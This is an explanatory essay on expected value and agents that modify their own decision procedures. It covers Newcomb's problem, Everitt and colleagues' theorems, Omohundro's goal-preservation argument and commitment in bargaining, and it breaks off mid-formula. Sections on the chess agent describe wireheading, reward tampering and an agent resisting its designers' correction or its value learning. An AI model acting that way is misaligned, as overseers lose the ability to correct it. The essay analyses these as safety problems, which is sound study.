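# Expected value and changing one's own decision procedure

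## Choosing an act and choosing how to choose

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what will follow from its choices. Its standard rule is to pick the option with the highest expected value (often called "expected utility"), which is the average of the option's possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own goals. Agents mostly apply the rule to things outside themselves, such as bets and medicines. But an agent may also be able to change how it will choose later, for example by training a habit or, if it is a computer program, by rewriting its own code. Such a change has consequences too, so the agent can ask whether changing has a higher expected value than staying as it is.

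Sometimes it does. One example is Satan's Apple, a case that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne published in 2004 and that *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) retells. Satan cuts an apple in half, then cuts the remaining half in half, and so on without end. He will offer Eve the first piece in a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so she will have been offered every piece within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to Eve, so the first is worth 1/2 and the second 1/4. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden, which is worth 10 to her. Eve knows all this and believes that each of her decisions has no bearing on the others.

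Suppose she is considering the first piece. If she is going to accept infinitely many of the others, refusing this one will not save her. If she is going to accept only finitely many, taking this one will not ruin her. Either way she is better off by 1/2 if she accepts. The same reasoning covers every later piece, so she accepts them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9, when refusing everything would have left her at 0. She could see this coming from the start. Now let Eve bind herself before the first offer, that is, irrevocably fix her later choices in advance. If she settles on the first 100 pieces and no more, she eats nearly the whole apple, stays in the Garden and comes out almost 10 units ahead of where her usual way of deciding would have taken her. (No number of pieces is the best one to settle on, since 101 beats 100. Meacham's remedy is to let an agent in this position take any option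 within a tiny margin of the upper limit.)

### Expected value

The general form of the calculation, for an act *a*, is

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*w* if *a*) × u(*w*)

The sum runs over every way *w* the world might turn out. Here u(*w*) is the utility of *w*, and P(*w* if *a*) is the probability that *w* comes about if the agent does *a*.

A course chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, has a small example with two outcomes. A student is wondering whether to study for an exam. She puts these numbers on the possibilities:

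| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | utility 1, probability 0.9 | utility −8, probability 0.1 |
| Don't study | utility 5, probability 0.2 | utility −2, probability 0.8 |

Studying has an expected value of (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −8) = 0.1. Not studying has an expected value of (0.2 × 5) + (0.8 × −2) = −0.6, so she should study.

Studying changes how likely she is to pass, so she can't rule it out just because she would be better off not having studied whether she passes (5 against 1) or fails (−2 against −8). Decision theorists call an option dominant when it is better in every state of the world, as not studying appears to be here. Eve's argument for taking each piece of apple also relies on dominance, but it is harder to fault because taking one piece does nothing to make her take the others. Whether one may reason by dominance depends on how the states are related to the act, and the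 main dispute in decision theory is about which relation matters.

### Acts, policies, procedures and goals

An agent that reasons about itself has to distinguish four things, all of which appear in Eve's case. An act is what she does at one moment, such as accepting the third piece. A policy is a plan that gives an act for every situation she might meet, such as accepting the first 100 pieces and refusing the rest. Her decision procedure is whatever turns her beliefs, goals and options into a choice. Here, it is weighing each offer by itself and taking the better option. Her utility function is the numbers she feeds into that procedure, which are the sizes of the pieces and the −10 for expulsion.

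The formal literature has close counterparts for these. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines a strategy, another word for a policy, as a specification of which action to take, or the probability of taking each action, at every choice point in a decision tree. *On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) treats a decision theory as a function that takes a decision problem and some of the agent's attitudes, such as the probabilities it assigns, and returns the set of options the agent may rationally take. That set can contain several options, whereas a decision procedure has to end in one choice.

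Two agents can arrive at the same policy by different procedures. One might calculate expected values at every step while the other follows a list of instructions that somebody else calculated earlier. Meacham says that standard decision theory, as he understands it, is about which acts an agent ought to perform and not about how it ought to reason, so the second agent need not be doing anything wrong. The same procedure can also produce quite different policies in agents with different goals.

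Where does self-modification fit? Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give a model that makes it an ordinary act. In the usual formal picture an agent and its environment take turns. The agent's policy looks at the whole history so far and picks an action, the environment returns an observation, and the cycle repeats. Everitt and colleagues split each action into two parts:

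action = (world action, next policy)

The world action is what the agent does to its surroundings. The next policy picks the agent's following action, which again includes a choice of policy. The agent can stay unchanged by selecting its current policy again. In a second version of the model, the agent selects its next utility function, which determines its later policy. Both versions deliberately exaggerate the agent's powers by letting it make almost any change to itself at any time.

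Learning does not count as self-modification here. A policy takes the entire history as its input, so an agent that behaves differently after new evidence may still be following the same policy. Everitt and colleagues also mention self-modifications that save computing time but leave the agent acting essentially as before. The time saved can be reason enough to make them.

If a self-modification is an act, its expected value comes from the same formula as any other act's, and its consequences include the changed agent's later choices. Some everyday decisions also require people to predict their own later choices as they would predict any other event. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar. Her best plan would be to go and not drink, but she believes that she will give in and drink if she goes, so staying at home has the higher expected value. Many formal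 treatments avoid this difficulty by assuming how the agent will choose later. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* values each point in a decision tree by assuming that the agent, once there, will go on maximizing the expectation of the same utility function. Self-modification can make this assumption false.

### Two ways to fill in the probability

So far P(*w* if *a*) has been what Meacham calls a place holder. To fill it in, an agent needs a counterfactual, an account of what would happen if it chose a given option, including options it will not choose. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are two ways of supplying one.

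Under EDT the blank holds the conditional probability P(*w* | *a*), which equals P(*w* and *a*) divided by P(*a*). The agent supposes it has learned that it does *a* and judges how likely *w* is given that. Under CDT the blank holds the probability that *w* would come about if the agent did *a*, where the act affects this probability only through what it would cause.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. This is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, because it suggests that the coin favors heads, but the first toss has no effect on the second. Similarly, an act can be evidence of a desirable state of the world without helping to produce it.

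Philosophers have made the causal reading precise in several ways. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) uses the method now common in statistics, in which each variable has an equation that determines it from its causes. To evaluate an act, one deletes the equation that would normally determine what the agent does, sets the act by hand, and updates only the variables that the act influences. An EDT agent picks the act *a* with the highest E(U | A = *a*), the average utility among agents who in fact do *a*. A CDT agent picks the act with the highest E(U(*a*)), the average utility if something outside the model made everyone do *a*. David Lewis's older version of CDT instead averages over hypotheses about what depends causally on the act, weighting each by its probability before the agent considers any particular option.

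For the student the choice of reading makes no difference. Studying helps to cause a pass and is also evidence of one.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the two theories differ is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a reliable predictor forecast the choice, then put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left it empty if the forecast was two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast, cares only about the money, and can no longer affect the boxes' contents.

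| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the agent is 95% confident that the forecast matches its choice, whichever choice it makes. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* works through the EDT calculation. One-boxing has an expected value of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and two-boxing has an expected value of (0.05 × 1,001,000) + (0.95 × 1,000) = 51,000. Under EDT, the agent should therefore take one box. With these payoffs, the same is true whenever the forecast is right more than 50.05% of the time.

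Under CDT, the predictor's accuracy does not affect which option is better. Let *p* be the probability that the million is already in the box. The choice cannot change what is in the box, so *p* is the same for both options. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000 × *p* and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000 × *p* + 1,000, so CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the value of *p*.

This argument has the same form as the student's dominance argument, and defenders of CDT and EDT disagree about whether it avoids the original's flaw. Defenders of CDT think it does, because studying affects the exam result but the choice of boxes does not affect their contents. Defenders of EDT reply that the contents are still far from independent of the choice in the sense that matters for prediction, and that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million. Against this, the course chapter gives the example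 of a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend would advise taking both boxes, whatever was inside. Stalnaker (1980), in a letter to Lewis that helped to start causal decision theory, held that a two-boxer has no reason to wish they had chosen differently, because a different choice would have changed only the fair betting odds and not the facts.

The dispute is still open. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favored taking both boxes and 31% favored taking one. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that a predictor using ordinary statistical patterns could be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices, contrary to those who have dismissed the case as science fiction. In such realistic versions, Neal argues, the rational choice is to take both boxes.

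### When the change is the best act

In Neal's statement of the problem, the agent must have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier thinking might causally influence the forecast. If the agent instead hears about the boxes a day before the predictor examines it, the agent can also turn itself into the kind of agent that will take one box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a defender of CDT may approve of this preparation while holding that one-boxing itself is irrational when the moment comes.

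Sjölander's model shows why there is no contradiction. It has one variable for the act and a separate one for the decision theory the agent follows. The act comes too late to influence the forecast. The decision theory is in place earlier, and the predictor may be able to detect it, perhaps through body language or brain activity. For agents who follow a given decision theory, the average winnings are

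$1,000 × P(they take both boxes) + $1,000,000 × P(the predictor forecasts one-boxing)

If the predictor is right 95% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, an agent whose theory leads to one-boxing earns $950,000 on average, and an agent whose theory leads to two-boxing earns $51,000. These figures match the EDT calculation, but here the agent can cause the difference by changing its procedure before the prediction is made. This depends on how the predictor works. If it based its forecast only on the agent's age and education, changing the procedure would not change the forecast, and the two-boxing procedure would earn $1,000 more.

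The philosopher Brian Skyrms wrote in 1982, in a passage Meacham quotes, that the question of which decision method to use for a series of problems "is itself a decision problem". In Pettigrew's account of such a problem, the options are decision theories, the states are the problems the agent might later face, and the utility of a theory in a state is the utility of the option an agent following it would pick there. A theory is self-recommending if it is among the best by its own standard.

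Ranking ways of deciding already requires a way of deciding, which raises an obvious worry about circularity. An actual agent has no neutral standpoint, so it does the ranking with the procedure and the utility function it has at the time. The utility function matters as much as the procedure. If Eve could rewrite her goals so that expulsion had no disutility for her, she would eat the whole apple and count the result as worth 1. By her goals before the rewrite, that same future is worth −9, and the rewrite is a disaster. A change can always look good to the agent that results from it. The harder question is when changing how it decides can be an agent's best available act by its present goals, compared with every alternative, including leaving itself unchanged.

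## How a change to oneself is valued, and why an ideal agent often gains nothing

To compare a change to itself with staying as it is, an agent has to forecast a future in which the changed agent makes the decisions, and then value that future. It may mistakenly forecast as if its present self would still be choosing, or score the future by the goals it is about to adopt instead of the goals it has now. Everitt and colleagues work out the consequences of each mistake in a model where every action combines a world action with a choice of the agent's next policy or utility function. They also prove that an agent that makes neither mistake and starts with an optimal policy has nothing to gain from changing it.

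### The model in more detail

Utility in this model builds up over time. At every step the utility function gives the history so far a number between 0 and 1. The agent adds these numbers up, multiplying each by a factor γ (gamma) for every step it has to wait, where γ lies between 0 and 1. A constant utility of *x* per step is therefore worth

*x* + γ*x* + γ²*x* + … = *x* / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 this comes to 10*x*. No step can bring more than 1, so no future is worth more than 10. The agent also has beliefs, which assign a nonzero probability to each possible observation after any history and action.

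An agent can't choose its next policy from the set of all policies. A policy is a rule for choosing world actions and further policies, and a counting argument in the style of Cantor shows that there are always more such rules than things for them to choose between. Everitt and colleagues instead let the agent choose from a set of names, such as computer programs, and accept that some policies have no name. They prove that one can always add a name for an optimal policy, so the restriction need not prevent the agent from choosing optimally.

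Choosing its next goals gives an agent at least as much control over its behavior as choosing its next policy. For any policy, there is a utility function that returns 1 if the latest action is the one the policy would have taken and 0 otherwise. An agent that adopts this function will follow the policy.

### Three ways to value a change

Without self-modification, an action is worth the expected utility of the next step plus γ times the value of everything after it. Self-modification leaves two things in this recipe open. One is whose utility function judges the future: the one the agent has now, or the one it will have by then. The other is whose policy the agent expects to be choosing its actions. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by their answers:

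- hedonistic: E[u(next) + γ × V(present policy continues)]
- ignorant: E[u(now) + γ × V(present policy continues)]
- realistic: E[u(now) + γ × V(installed policy takes over)]

Here u(now) is the utility function the agent has when it evaluates the action, and u(next) is the one it will have after the action. V is the value of what follows, and E is the average over the observations the agent might receive.

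The running example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves as lines of text and receives the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. Its utility is the latest reward. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can submit a certain command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

An example with invented numbers shows how the three agents differ. Suppose an agent that stays unchanged has a 0.6 chance of winning at each step, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. If it changes, it no longer has a reason to play well, and its chance of winning falls to 0.1. Let γ be 0.9, and count from the first step after the decision.

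| Agent | Utility function that judges | Policy expected to act | Value of changing | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Present | Future | 1 | 6 |

The hedonistic agent scores the changed future with the new function, which returns 1 at every step, so it values the change at 10 × 1 = 10. The ignorant agent scores the future by wins but expects to keep playing as it does now, so it values both changing and staying the same at 10 × 0.6 = 6. The realistic agent also scores by wins but accounts for how the change would affect its play, so it values changing at 10 × 0.1 = 1 and staying the same at 6.

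In all three rows, an agent that changes will win a tenth of its games, whatever it expected. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function, averaged over the futures its actions actually lead to. By that measure, changing scores 1 and staying scores 6 in every row, and only the realistic agent's own calculation matches these scores.

### What each kind of agent will do

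The three main theorems in the paper, numbered 14 to 16, extend these comparisons to every environment the model allows.

By Theorem 14, a policy that installs the constant function at every step is optimal for a hedonistic agent, whatever the agent does in the world meanwhile. No step can bring more than 1, so no future can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and a utility function that always returns 1 reaches that ceiling. Better foresight would not help this agent, because it would still value the change at 10 even if it correctly predicted that it would lose nearly every game afterward. Everitt and colleagues regard this as the most troubling of the failures, because the changed agent may care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score and could be hard to stop. Or it might not mind being shut down. They leave open which conditions lead to which outcome.

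By Theorem 15, an ignorant agent values two policies equally if they differ only in which successor they install at one point. The agent expects its current policy to continue in both cases, so it forecasts the same actions, observations and utility. It is therefore indifferent between leaving itself alone and installing something useless, and an arbitrary tie-break can ruin it. An agent is usually ignorant because its designers pictured it as separate from the world it acts on, which leaves out cases like a Mars rover driving into a rock and damaging its own computer. But an agent could also have a correct model of how its actions affect it and still use the ignorant formula to choose among them.

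Under Theorem 16, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic formula, then every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. The first action is optimal by assumption. Now suppose that the policy at some later step acts optimally, but its action installs a successor that would respond badly to some observation. Because that observation has a probability above zero, installing the successor has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the original policy. The action was therefore not optimal, which contradicts the supposition. So the successor must act optimally too, and the same argument applies to its own successor.

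A realistic agent may still adopt a successor that does equally well, including one that does the same things with less computation, but it can't do better by changing. A lemma in the paper's appendix shows why. However an agent rewrites itself over time, there is a single fixed policy that does, at each point, whatever the version then in charge would have done. This policy takes the same world actions, so it gets the same observations with the same probabilities and collects the same utility. An agent that starts with the right policy can therefore achieve anything a series of successors can, without ever changing.

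### Hibbard's earlier result

Hibbard (2012) had already proved something similar in *Model-based Utility Functions*. In Hibbard's version, a policy also returns an action together with the policy to use next, and the agent picks the pair with the highest value. The agent always picks its present policy again. For it to switch, another policy would have to be strictly better at that point, and therefore strictly better after some particular observation. The other policy's choice after that observation would then have to beat the original policy's, which is impossible because the original policy is defined as making the best choice after every history.

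Hibbard's argument depends heavily on the word "strictly". He assumes that the agent keeps its present policy whenever that policy ties for best, because changing would take effort and bring no improvement. (The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had also required a strict gain for the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps.) As Everitt and colleagues point out, Hibbard's argument shows only that one of the optimal policies avoids self-modification. The same is true of an ignorant agent, for which all successors tie. Theorem 16 drops the assumption and shows that however a realistic agent breaks ties, every policy it can end up with still acts optimally. This result is more useful for safety because it rules out bad changes, rather than only showing that good behavior is possible.

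Hibbard argues that an agent can improve its predictions without ever changing its policy. It does this by looking back at its history, a kind of learning the framework already includes. It can't assess a new way of predicting by looking forward, because it would have to use its existing predictions to do so. Looking forward does let the agent assess a change to its utility function or discount rate, but it won't make either change.

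### Limits of the theorem

Theorem 16 covers only the path the agent takes. A successor may have a terrible plan for positions that arise after a queen move it never makes. This does no harm in the model, because the agent never reaches those positions. A real machine might reach one if a hardware fault caused a stray move, or if it took over a game that somebody else began.

The theorem also starts from an optimal policy, which may not exist. Eve had none when Satan offered her the apple, because whatever number of pieces she settled on, one more would have been better. Her case falls outside the model because of discounting, not self-modification. Discounting ensures that events in the distant future make little difference to the total. But however many pieces Eve has considered, keeping her place in the Garden is still worth 10 to her and still depends on whether she accepts infinitely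 many of the remaining pieces. A more ordinary agent may have an optimal policy available but follow a worse one, and then a change can be an improvement.

Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge, as a limitation, that their agent knows exactly which of its actions will modify it and how. They would like to replace it with an agent that has to learn this.

Finally, the theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to its inputs. The chess agent can't gain by setting its utility to 1, but it might still reprogram the chessboard to report a reward of 1 at every step. Its utility is the latest reward, so this is worth 10 by its present utility function, and a realistic agent would do it. Hibbard, whose paper is mainly about this problem, proposes that the agent compute utility from a learned model of its environment instead of from its raw observations. In one of the paper's examples,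 the agent scores a point whenever its action matches the next value of a switch that it can observe. The switch is predictable on three steps out of four and random on the fourth, so an agent that watches it scores 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875 on average. The agent could also feed itself any observations it liked, but it would then lose track of the switch and score 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone. The paper's two examples support the proposal but don't prove that it works in general.

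### Why agents would keep their goals

The argument that Hibbard and Everitt and colleagues were formalizing comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that self-improving systems of almost any design would come to share certain tendencies, including a tendency to make their goals explicit as utility functions. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk on that paper, summarizes the reasoning about goals. A change to an agent's own software affects its entire future. The agent benefits if the change makes its algorithms more efficient, but if the change subtly alters its goals, it may act badly by the standard of its present goals. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and that, through a random mutation or an arsonist's suggestion, acquires the goal of burning them. It would then actively work against its original goal. Omohundro concludes that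 agents will study themselves carefully before changing anything and will guard their present goals, since a future self that maximized some other utility would serve those goals less well.

This is the realistic agent's calculation without the mathematics. Everitt and colleagues add that it works only if the agent anticipates what a modification will do and judges the result by its current utility function. In their formulation, a hedonistic agent meets neither condition, and it would abandon its goals even if it met the first.

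Omohundro allows for three exceptions, which all arise because an agent's utility function is physically stored in the world. The first is a utility function that refers to itself, for example one that counts the time during which the function stored in the agent has the value zero. An agent with this utility function does best by overwriting it. The second is a utility function that takes up so much memory that the agent would rather delete the parts it expects never to use. In the third, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, the agent adopts a taste for retaliation and lets others see it, so that they leave the agent alone. Omohundro thought the first two unlikely to matter much.

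In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the argument by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown to us. Gallow treats her desires as drawn at random from all possible desires and asks which choices we should expect her to make. Rationality alone makes her more likely than not to favor keeping her desires, but Gallow finds that this doesn't hold for surviving or acquiring resources. Gallow also warns against assuming that it is rational to pursue whatever would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help most people with their goals, but most people sensibly don't try to become one, because the attempt would demand too much of them and would probably fail. Likewise, an agent may prefer to keep its goal but decline to spend half its resources guarding it.

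In one of Gallow's cases, Sia best serves her goal by changing it. She has two buttons and wants only to push the left one as often as possible. Pushing the left button makes her want only to push the right one, and pushing the right button makes her want only to push the left one again. She never pushes the left button if she protects her goal, but pushes it every other time if she lets the goal change. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a utility of 1 per left push, letting it change is worth 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, compared with 0 for keeping it.

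This is consistent with Theorem 16. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the agent can combine any world action with any successor, so it could push the left button and keep its goal. Sia can't, because pushing the button also changes her goal. She accepts the change in order to push the button, but she would do better still if she could push it without the change.

### The timing problem

Omohundro assumes that an agent would be making a mistake if it gave up its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny this in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They are responding to Bostrom's (2012) instrumental convergence thesis that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these are useful for almost anything. Keeping one's final goals is usually counted among these intermediate goals.

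Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Defenders of the thesis can appeal only to means-rationality, since they want the thesis to hold for agents with any ends. But Southan and colleagues argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

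In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a certain button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing it, and on the second day she stops because she no longer wants a blue wall. According to the argument, she never failed at a goal she had at the time, because she worked toward the blue wall for as long as she wanted it.

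Southan and colleagues claim only that Marian breaks no rule of means-rationality by changing her goal. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that AI systems will drop theirs. They also don't think Marian gains anything by changing, whereas a hedonistic agent would gain by switching to an easy goal. Their claim is about coherence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* notes that what it would be coherent for someone to do can differ from what they have reason to do. Marian might have excellent reasons to keep her goal, for example if she would be happier with a blue wall.

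Critics can object that Marian went wrong on the first day, when she left the button alone. She wanted a blue wall and could see that there would be none unless she went on wanting it, so she passed up a necessary means. Southan and colleagues discuss this as the "delay objection". They agree that it is normally irrational to make sure now that one will lack the means later. It would presumably have been irrational, for example, for Marian to throw away her only brush on the first evening. But they make an exception when the means is continuing to have the goal, because the agent can then fail to achieve the goal only after she has stopped having it, and by then she is not failing at any goal of hers.

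The critics can reply that Marian's rationality depends on whether she takes the necessary means to her goal while she has it, and that wanting a blue wall tomorrow is one of those means. Failing to achieve the goal would not make her irrational, since people can fail after taking every sensible step or succeed by luck after taking none.

Whether Marian should keep her goal depends on what she counts when she compares her possible futures. If she counts blue walls, keeping the goal gives her one and dropping it gives her none. If she counts the times she fails at a goal she has at that moment, both futures score zero and she may choose either. An agent that maximizes expected value in the sense used here counts walls. Its utility function applies to whole histories, so it now gives an unpainted wall a low value whatever it will want by then. For such an agent the critics are right, and giving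 up the goal is an error at the moment of choice. The timing problem is a stronger objection to the broader claim that any intelligent agent with a goal must protect it. That claim needs a premise about how the agent values its future, as Theorems 14 and 16 also imply.

### When keeping the goal is the problem

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the original utility function, and so assume that it captures what the designers want. If it doesn't, the agent's reluctance to change works against them. Suppose the designers of the chess agent discover that it wins by exploiting a flaw in its opponent's program. They want to give it a new utility function, under which it would play properly and win with chance 0.4. By its present utility function this correction lowers the value of its future from 6 to 4, so a realistic agent will resist it. (The formal model includes only changes that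 the agent makes to itself, but the same valuation applies when somebody else makes them.)

The same problem can arise when an agent learns about values. Designers might give an agent a provisional utility function and have it revise the function as it learns what people want. Measured by the provisional function, the revisions are a loss, so a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. A design by Daniel Dewey, which Hibbard describes, suggests a way to avoid this. The agent has a pool of possible utility functions and weights each one according to what it observes. New evidence changes the weights but not the rule that turns evidence into utilities, so the agent has no old function to protect from being replaced.

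Everitt and colleagues raise a similar concern about exploration. An agent that always does what looks best may never discover that its picture of the world is wrong. Designers therefore often make agents occasionally act at random, or act on a hypothesis drawn at random from their beliefs. These schemes typically lower expected utility according to the agent's current beliefs, so a realistic agent may remove them.

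*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) takes up both worries. It looks for goals that lead an agent to accept updates, and it also requires these goals to be "recursively corrigible", meaning that any agents a goal gives an incentive to create must have recursively corrigible goals too. Without this condition, an agent could accept every update and build a successor that accepts none. The paper also defines an incentive to tamper with one's own goal. Its test uses the agent's present goal to value ending up in a situation with a changed goal, and caps that value at what the same situation would be worth with the goal intact. If the cap alters which actions are best, the agent stood to gain from the change itself. By this test, Sia has no incentive to tamper, since she would be better off pushing her button and keeping her goal, but Omohundro's agent with the self-referring utility function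 does.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a less deliberate way to stop learning. Drawing on earlier work by Wang and colleagues, it argues that changes which raise an agent's expected performance can also weaken the statistical conditions it needs to learn later. For example, if an agent can expand its own capacity without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer be enough for it to generalize. The agent could then keep receiving its designers' corrections to little effect. An ideal realistic agent would count this loss against the change, but only to the extent that the loss mattered to its present goals.

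### What the agent has become must not matter

The result that an ideal agent gains nothing rests on an assumption that Everitt and colleagues call modification independence. Under this assumption, two agents that have taken the same world actions and made the same observations, but have rewritten themselves differently, should expect the same observations next, and a utility function should give both histories the same number. Everitt and colleagues consider the assumption mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals are fairly secure. For utilities, it also means that the designers don't have to punish self-modification. Punishing it might prevent harmless changes such as faster code.

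The assumption lets one fixed policy stand in for a whole series of successors. The policy takes the same actions as the successors, but its internal makeup differs from theirs. If that difference can affect the agent's utility or its surroundings, the fixed policy may be worth less than the successors.

Omohundro's exceptions show how this can happen. A utility function that refers to its own stored value violates the part of the assumption that concerns utilities. A taste for retaliation violates the part that concerns beliefs, because others treat the agent differently once they have seen that taste. The exception involving memory arises because the model ignores the memory an agent uses. Hibbard similarly has to assume that the environment can neither read nor write to the agent's program.

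Newcomb's predictor reads an agent's decision procedure, or something close to it. Two agents may have done and seen exactly the same things up to the day of the examination, yet one will find a million dollars in the opaque box and the other will find nothing, because they were disposed to choose differently.

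## Gains from how others respond to what one is

Sellers, drivers and business rivals predict how an agent will choose, and they often act on that prediction before the agent chooses. Newcomb's predictor is an extreme example. By changing how it decides, an agent can change how others treat it, and the benefits of better treatment may outweigh the drawbacks of the change.

The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so is useless, because the seller knows what the house is worth to him. The buyer therefore makes it true by signing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000 in all, so he would refuse. The seller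 can see this and accepts $16,000 if that is still better than no sale. The buyer then gains $4,000 and never pays the forfeit.

The bet works only if the seller knows about it and can't undo it. Schelling points out that the seller might offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it. He adds that if both sides can bind themselves and can hear each other, whoever commits first wins. If they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding demand before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. Dutta (2024) builds on Schelling's theory with a formal model in which backing down from a demand carries a penalty. The two sides either make compatible demands and agree at once, or make incompatible ones and settle later through concessions that bring the penalty.

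Schelling's buyer keeps his goals and changes his incentives. He would have behaved the same way if he had acquired a strong distaste for paying more than $16,000.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a case in which the agent's own character has to take the place of the bet. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver stops, and he promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. He is "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows that he would not pay. He is also transparent, meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies. The driver therefore knows that he would not pay, and she leaves him there.

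Parfit argues that the man cannot decide to keep the promise just because he would gain by deciding to, since nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. If he can decide to pay, he must believe that he is going to stop being never self-denying, and the driver, reading his face, will be convinced only if that belief is true. So he has to become trustworthy, which means he will later pay even though paying then brings him nothing.

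*Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a page on the AI alignment research website Alignment Forum, retells the story with a driver who is expert at reading faces and a traveler who will die without the ride. The payment is $1,000, and the traveler values their life at $1,000,000. If the driver reads faces perfectly, being trustworthy is worth $999,000 to the traveler, and being never self-denying is worth nothing.

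The driver doesn't have to judge travelers very accurately. Suppose she judges either kind of traveler correctly 60% of the time and gives a lift only to those she trusts. A trustworthy traveler can expect 0.6 × 999,000 = $599,400. One who would never pay can expect 0.4 × 1,000,000 = $400,000. Trustworthiness is the better disposition as long as she is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

### The direct cost and the indirect gain

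On Parfit's account, an agent with a new disposition will sometimes do what is worse for itself, but it can lose less by doing so than it gains from having the disposition. The traveler loses the $1,000 and gains the lift. An example with two competing firms shows how the loss and the gain vary with the size of the change.

The firms choose their outputs, q1 and q2, at the same time. They have no costs, and both sell at a price of 1 − q1 − q2. Firm 1's profit is highest when it produces (1 − q2)/2, and firm 2's is highest when it produces (1 − q1)/2. If both maximize profit, each produces 1/3, the price is 1/3, and each earns 1/9.

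Suppose firm 1 visibly changes its goal, so that it values every unit it sells at 1/4 more than the price it gets. It will then produce (1 + 1/4 − q2)/2. The rival sees that firm 1 now wants to produce more, and does best by cutting back. Firm 1 then produces 1/2 and the rival 1/4, at a price of 1/4. The rival earns 1/16 and firm 1 earns 1/8, which is more than firm 1 earned when it aimed only at profit.

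If the rival had kept its output at 1/3, firm 1's larger output would have reduced the price to 1/6 and firm 1's profit to 1/12, a direct loss of 1/36. But the rival's cut in output raises the price by 1/12 on every unit firm 1 sells, an indirect gain of 1/24. The net gain is 1/72.

If firm 1 adds an extra value of τ (tau) per unit, the direct cost is 4τ²/9 and the indirect gain is τ(1 + 2τ)/9:

| Extra value per unit | Direct cost | Indirect gain | Change in profit |
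|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00004 | 0.00113 | +0.00109 |
| 0.10 | 0.00444 | 0.01333 | +0.00889 |
| 0.25 | 0.02778 | 0.04167 | +0.01389 |
| 0.50 | 0.11111 | 0.11111 | 0 |

For a small change, the cost is tiny compared with the gain. A firm that maximizes profit is at the flat top of its profit curve, so a small step to either side loses almost nothing. The rival's output is not at firm 1's preferred level, so a small change in it has a larger effect on firm 1's profit. The direct cost grows with the square of τ and eventually exceeds the gain. Firm 1 does best when τ is 1/4, and any value above 1/2 leaves it worse off than before.

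The agents in Theorem 16 of Everitt and colleagues cannot make this gain, because their environment responds only to their actions. By contrast, the rival here responds to firm 1's goal before firm 1 has produced anything.

### Almost every game

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove that the same thing happens very widely. In their model each player has a true payoff Π (in the example, profit) but chooses actions to maximize a perceived payoff:

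perceived payoff = Π + B(τ)

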